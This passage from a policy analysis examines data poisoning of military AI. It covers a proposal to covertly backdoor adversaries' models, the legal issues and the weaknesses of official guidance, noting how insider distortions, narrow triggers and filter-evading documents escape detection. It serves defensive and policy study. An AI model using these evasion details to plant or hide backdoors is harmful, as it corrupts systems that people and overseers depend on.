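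She finds that flooding a decision support system with noisy data may be enough to confuse commanders who have little time, so an attacker need not plant a precise falsehood. She also finds that foreign interference is difficult to distinguish from an ordinary fault, because complex systems also fail by accident. She concludes that people are more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, because attackers can deceive them and they may lose skills they hand over to machines.

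Scenarios like these can help officials find weaknesses in a plan, such as two headquarters that depend on the same cable or allies who disagree about how to respond to an attack. The study recommends rehearsing with secondary systems, and a scenario is a good way to find out which ones are missing. But because its writers choose what happens, a scenario can't show how often adversaries corrupt data or whether an attack would succeed. Describing one scenario as less likely is also a matter of judgement.

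The workshop has similar limits because it reflects the opinions of a group of experts, and leaders in a real crisis might choose differently. Participants considered an imagined attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by kinetic strikes, such as missiles, and then cyber operations. This order contrasts with the common assumption that a cyber operation is milder than a missile.

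### The case for poisoning an enemy's data

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of military AI in countries such as China and Russia. The Lieber Institute published the article on a West Point forum that does not endorse its contributors' views.

He wants the poisoning to begin in peacetime, so that an adversary's systems are already unreliable when they reach the battlefield. He argues that US covert action law would permit this if the president approved it in a formal finding and Congress were notified. The riskiest method, and the most likely to work, would be for an engineer inside the adversary's programme to secretly add small distortions over time or plant a backdoor. Poisoning costs relatively little, but finding it would cost the adversary a lot. If the adversary's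 commanders began to distrust their AI, they might also return to slower human methods.

The poisoning experiments partly support Conti, because an insider with access to fine-tuning data might need relatively few poisoned examples. But the same poisoned data can work well in one training run and poorly in another, and a covert attacker often could not test the finished model to see whether it had worked. Conti accepts that poisoning can make misidentification more likely but cannot guarantee it.

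His two benefits are also hard to obtain together. A backdoor is useful in battle only if the adversary doesn't know about it, but then the adversary has no reason to lose confidence in its AI. An adversary that discovers the backdoor may stop trusting the system, but it can also retrain the system. The United States could try to spread doubt without revealing the backdoor, though any warning would probably prompt a search.

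Retaliation is a serious objection, and Conti raises it himself. He considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. If poisoning became normal, the countries that depend most on outside data would have the most to lose.

The US government already allows data manipulation in some operations. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 lets vetted companies manipulate or destroy data in foreign networks under federal supervision, according to Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*. However, the programme targets cybercrime and does not authorise poisoning another army's AI.

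Bresnick and Probasco warn that data poisoning meant only to fool a targeting system could also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. If China found a backdoor in a missile warning system during a crisis over Taiwan, its leaders could not be sure whether it was a precaution or preparation for an attack, and they might act before it could be used against them. The deniability that Conti sees as an advantage would be a problem here, because an adversary that blamed the United States for an ordinary software fault would be unlikely to believe American denials.

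### Poisoning under the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies only once there is an armed conflict. Conti would follow the law's principles in peacetime as a matter of policy. But a backdoor planted in 2026 might take effect in a war in 2030, and the law would then apply to anyone who used the backdoor.

Many of the rules of armed conflict cover only "attacks". The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding work by international lawyers, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. By that standard, data poisoning that could make a drone fire at the wrong building is probably an attack, but poisoning that makes it overlook a tank may not be.

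The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim at military targets and forbids methods whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Conti would poison only systems with a military purpose, which is easier if an insider can reach a military dataset. Poisoning a public dataset is much harder to justify. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in public ship pictures that one enemy navy and 40 civilian users, such as coastguards and insurers, use to train their models. If each model has a 50 percent chance of acquiring the backdoor, the attacker has an even chance of compromising the navy's model and can expect to compromise 20 civilian models.

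Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including calling off an attack if they learn that it would break these rules. The table compares three kinds of poisoning.

| Kind of poisoning | Who is exposed | Can the attacker estimate the harm? | Can he stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
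| Backdoor in a military dataset, with a trigger he controls | Mainly one military system and people near its targets | Roughly, for each use | Yes, by not using the trigger |
| Widespread false labels in a military dataset | The same system, at any time | Poorly, because errors may occur anywhere | No, once the system is in use |
| Backdoor in a public dataset | Civilian users as well | Poorly, because he doesn't know who trains on it | Only if the trigger doesn't occur by chance |

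Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, which is the easiest kind to defend. But triggers can be broader than their makers intended, as Hughes and colleagues found with politicians' names. A trigger based on a pattern painted on American frigates might also respond to a similar pattern on a ferry.

The enemy's reaction could also endanger civilians. If their ship-identification system kept misidentifying American frigates as trawlers, they might eventually treat every trawler as a possible warship. The enemy would be responsible for any unlawful attack on a fishing boat, but planners who could foresee that reaction should include it in their estimate of civilian harm.

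Making warships look like trawlers raises another legal problem, which Conti does not discuss. The law allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys, but it forbids perfidy, which includes killing or wounding an enemy by posing as a protected civilian. A frigate that slipped past an enemy who took it for a trawler might be using a lawful ruse. If it opened fire while the enemy still believed it was a fishing boat, the attack might be perfidious. Lawyers would have to decide whether it matters that the frigate deceived a machine.

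The same law supports only some of the critics' objections. It restricts data poisoning that is likely to kill civilians or damage their property, but purely economic losses generally do not count in the proportionality test. It also does not prohibit an operation for risking escalation, so military lawyers could approve one that political leaders would have good reason to refuse.

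## Official guidance compared with the evidence

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA and five partner agencies published in May 2025, is the most complete allied guidance on protecting data from poisoning. It came out before the 250-document experiment and most of the other recent poisoning studies, and some of its advice no longer fits the evidence.

### Three risks and ten practices

The agencies describe three risks. An organisation may depend on data or models that others supplied, an attacker may poison the data, or the data a system processes may drift from its training data. The table summarises their ten recommended practices.

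| Practice | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and record provenance | Knowledge of where data came from |
| Check hashes in storage and transit | Detection of changes |
| Sign original data and every revision | Detection of changes, and a record of who approved them |
| Use trusted infrastructure, such as secure enclaves | Secrecy and protection from changes |
| Classify data and control access | Secrecy, and limits on who can change data |
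| Encrypt data | Secrecy |
| Use certified storage devices | Secrecy |
| Use privacy techniques, such as masking and federated learning | Secrecy |
| Erase old drives securely | Secrecy |
| Keep reassessing the risks | Some of each |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* notes that these practices are not specific to AI. Half of them mainly keep data secret. Only the first practice deals directly with whether data was sound when it arrived, which was the problem with the broker's photographs.

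The agencies give more specific advice on poisoning under each risk and acknowledge its limits. They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They are less careful when they write that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, because Carlini and colleagues gave 6.5 percent as the minimum share of well-timed false edits that would reach a snapshot.

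The guidance is for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but it does not bind them, and the agencies offer it "as is", without guarantees. In December 2025, American, Australian and other allied agencies published principles, also non-binding, for using AI in industrial control systems.

### Adding clean data

The agencies recommend adding clean data during training to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, but only when the poisoned samples are few. In later experiments, however, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor.

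Data augmentation, which the agencies suggest as a way to get more data, could make this worse. It means making slightly altered copies of existing samples. If the ship partners made four copies of every image because they don't know which ones are doctored, they would have 5 million images. Of these, 1,500 would be doctored, five times as many as before but still 0.03 percent of the total. Cropping might remove the trigger from some copies, but the rest could strengthen the backdoor.

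The advice is better suited to poison that lowers a model's general quality, because that damage does depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. Clean data may also work better if it comes last. In experiments, later training on clean data removed some of the backdoors, but not the one that ran commands. An agency could therefore finish training on the data it trusts most, which takes little extra effort but isn't guaranteed to work.

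### Combining models

The agencies also suggest combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. They do not mention that the models should be trained on separate data, which Levine and Feizi's proof requires. If the partners trained five models with different designs on the same million images, all five would learn from the doctored photographs and might vote "trawler".

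The agencies' aims of protecting privacy and data integrity conflict when allies train a model together. To protect privacy, the agencies recommend secure multi-party computation, which lets partners calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. Like secure aggregation, it can also hide a false update.

### Telling an attack from drift

The agencies' rule that abrupt changes suggest an attack and gradual ones suggest drift does not help detect a backdoor. If patrol aircraft take a million pictures in a month and a backdoor's trigger appears in 10 of them, accuracy falls by only 0.001 percentage points even if the model gets all 10 wrong.

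The rule could also lead an operator to make a slow attack worse. Conti's proposed insider, who adds small distortions over time, would produce the gradual decline that the agencies associate with drift. Their remedy for drift includes retraining on the latest data, some of which the insider may have corrupted. The agencies do want operators to protect new data as carefully as the original training data and to retest the model whenever they add new data, but the insider would be authorised to handle that data.

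A fixed set of reference pictures with independently confirmed labels would help more. If the model still does well on those pictures but badly on new ones, the ships or the cameras have probably changed. If it does worse on the reference pictures after retraining, the new training data is suspect. Neither result would reveal a backdoor unless the reference set happened to contain the trigger.

### What a supplier can certify

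The agencies urge buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from "known compromised data". The broker could honestly sign such a certificate without ever having examined his photographs, so the wording gives suppliers a reason not to investigate.

The certificate would be more useful if it stated what the supplier had checked. Suppose reviewers who can recognise any doctored photograph they see examine about 1,200 of the broker's 20,000 photographs at random and find none. The navy can then be 95 percent confident that the broker doctored fewer than 50. That limit is meaningful because some backdoors in language models needed between 50 and 90 fine-tuning examples.

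Sampling cannot give the same assurance about web text, because a sample would miss a few hundred poisoned documents among billions. Developers depend on automatic filters instead. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. To get 250 documents past it, an attacker would have to place 250,000. By their estimate, that would still be only about 0.0003 percent of the data, and it is far fewer documents than the Pravda network publishes in a year.

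This calculation assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who finds one style of document that the filter always misses needs only 250 documents. The calculation also assumes that the filter never rejects clean text. If it rejected 0.1 percent of clean text, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens.

### Binding rules in the United States

Congress has started to turn some of this advice into law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to make contractors follow it. The section names data poisoning as a supply chain risk. It also covers the data used to develop a system, which seems broad enough to include a commercial model's pretraining data.

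The section also limits how strict the rules can be. The Pentagon must tailor them narrowly to each contractor's work and weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Congress set a mid-June 2026 deadline for a progress report but no deadline for the framework.

A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems and required a report on its current practices by 31 August 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, this policy must address data poisoning. However, Section 1512 lists model tampering and supply chain attacks but not data poisoning, which appears only in Section 1513.

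The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?* that the new AI rules are to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the programme that assesses defence contractors' security. But according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, due to start in November, and began a review to reduce paperwork. The AI rules may therefore have to be delayed until after the review or added to contracts another way.

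The technical standards come mostly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must use its general catalogue of security controls, but its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. A Department of Defense guide explains how to adapt security controls to AI systems and refers readers to NIST's frameworks. Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's work where it can. A contractor could follow all of this risk-management guidance without showing that the number of poisoned records in its data is below a given limit.

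### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers data more directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and make it relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pretrained components.

These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The ship identifier would be exempt if only the navy and defence agencies used it, but a system that assessed benefit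 claims would not be.

### GenAI.mil and the advice on sources

The agencies advise organisations to use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible", and to avoid web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it. Buyers of commercial language models can't follow this advice for pretraining data. The Pentagon's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, uses such models. It began with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, by which time more than 1.7 million people had used it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

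Such models learn partly from public information, as ExecutiveGov points out in an article promoting a conference on the subject. The Pentagon has cleared the new chatbots to handle sensitive but unclassified information. That clearance covers how well they protect the department's data, not whether the text they learned from is reliable.

Training a model only on vetted documents would not be a realistic alternative. If the Pentagon had 100 million vetted pages of 500 tokens each, it would have 50 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, which would be far less capable than commercial models. Using commercial models despite the advice is therefore defensible.

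The Pentagon has more choice over what the chatbots retrieve. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, GenAI.mil checks Gemini's answers against stored Google search results to reduce invented claims, and some service members worry that this could corrupt its data. Their concern is reasonable, because the false claims that audits found in public chatbots' answers seem to have come mostly from searches. For work that commanders will act on, the Pentagon could restrict searches to approved sources. Those sources would still need checking, since the outdated record of the Minab school reportedly came from the Pentagon's own intelligence agency.

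Offering three companies' models gives some protection. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers so that officials can use one model to check another. This works best if an insider has corrupted one company's model, but it may not help if all three collected the same poisoned web pages.

The Pentagon also has little time to examine new models. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes an "AI Model Parity" requirement in a January 2026 memorandum, under which the department should have new models within 30 days of their public release. A framework for assessing models, including testing procedures and security requirements, is not due until June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The June 2027 deadline falls 18 months after GenAI.mil opened.

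### What buyers can demand

Developers usually describe their pretraining data in broad categories, such as web pages, licensed material and synthetic text. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a somewhat more detailed summary. For large companies, it must include the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. A buyer could use this list to check for a major news site, but an attacker's small website would probably not be on it.

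A large customer could ask for more in its contract. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the web address and collection time of their pretraining data. If investigators later exposed a network of false websites, the Pentagon could ask the developer to search those records for the sites, without seeing the whole dataset. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend canary tests, in which the developer plants known malicious samples to see whether its filters catch them. The results would be more convincing if an outside evaluator chose the samples.

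An agency that buys a model also needs to know that the model answering its questions is the one it approved. It can check the hashes of the model's files if it has them, but not if the model runs on the developer's servers. Banerjee and Aarne propose regular hash checks, ideally through secure hardware, so that the agency would not have to rely on the developer's word.

The agencies want developers to describe their filtering methods and provide evidence that they work, but Banerjee and Aarne want the filters kept secret so that attackers cannot design poisoned data to evade them. A cleared evaluator could inspect the filters and give buyers only the detection and false-alarm rates, though these would apply only to the kinds of poisoning the evaluator tested. The Pentagon may be able to insist on such an inspection, but a small ally's navy probably could not unless it bought jointly with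 others.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposals

In their 2026 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies will not solve these problems alone and propose four government measures.

The first proposal is a series of exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to poison the companies' models. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, but by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that its proposals would impose no regulatory burden.

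The exercises might miss the attack an outsider is most likely to attempt. Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to test the poisoning of pretraining data, because the poison has to survive all the later training. They propose using separate test systems, since ruining a real training run could cost millions of dollars, but they aren't sure this would be realistic enough. They would also classify the results and share only anonymous lessons with the participating companies. This would help keep adversaries from learning the weaknesses, but an ally deciding whether to buy a model might not learn that it had failed.

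Banerjee and Aarne also want NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about 10 professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can devote 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion to an operation. Some of the measures they discuss would be expensive. Keeping a snapshot of the model at every step of training would help investigators find out when it changed, but for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, 100,000 snapshots would take 200 petabytes. They acknowledge the storage problem and call for research into a cheaper method.

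The third proposal is a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks. Companies may fear that such exchanges would break competition law, so the government would have to give them legal protection. Congress is considering a narrower scheme, which, like the centre, could share information only about attacks that somebody had noticed. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill in July 2026 that would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

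The last proposal is for three government research programmes, on detecting compromised models, securing the systems that train them, and controlling models that may already be compromised. Control may be the most useful for agencies that already depend on commercial models, because it does not require detecting the compromise first. For example, an agency could let a chatbot draft an intelligence report but block the report until a separate system had matched each claim to a source document. Banerjee and Aarne consider control the least developed of their approaches. Each check would also take time that a commander may not have.

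The proposals cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, to avoid burdening smaller developers. They would therefore apply to the models on GenAI.mil but not to a specialised system like the ship identifier. The information-sharing centre would have only American members, so allies using the same models would have to learn about attacks through other channels.
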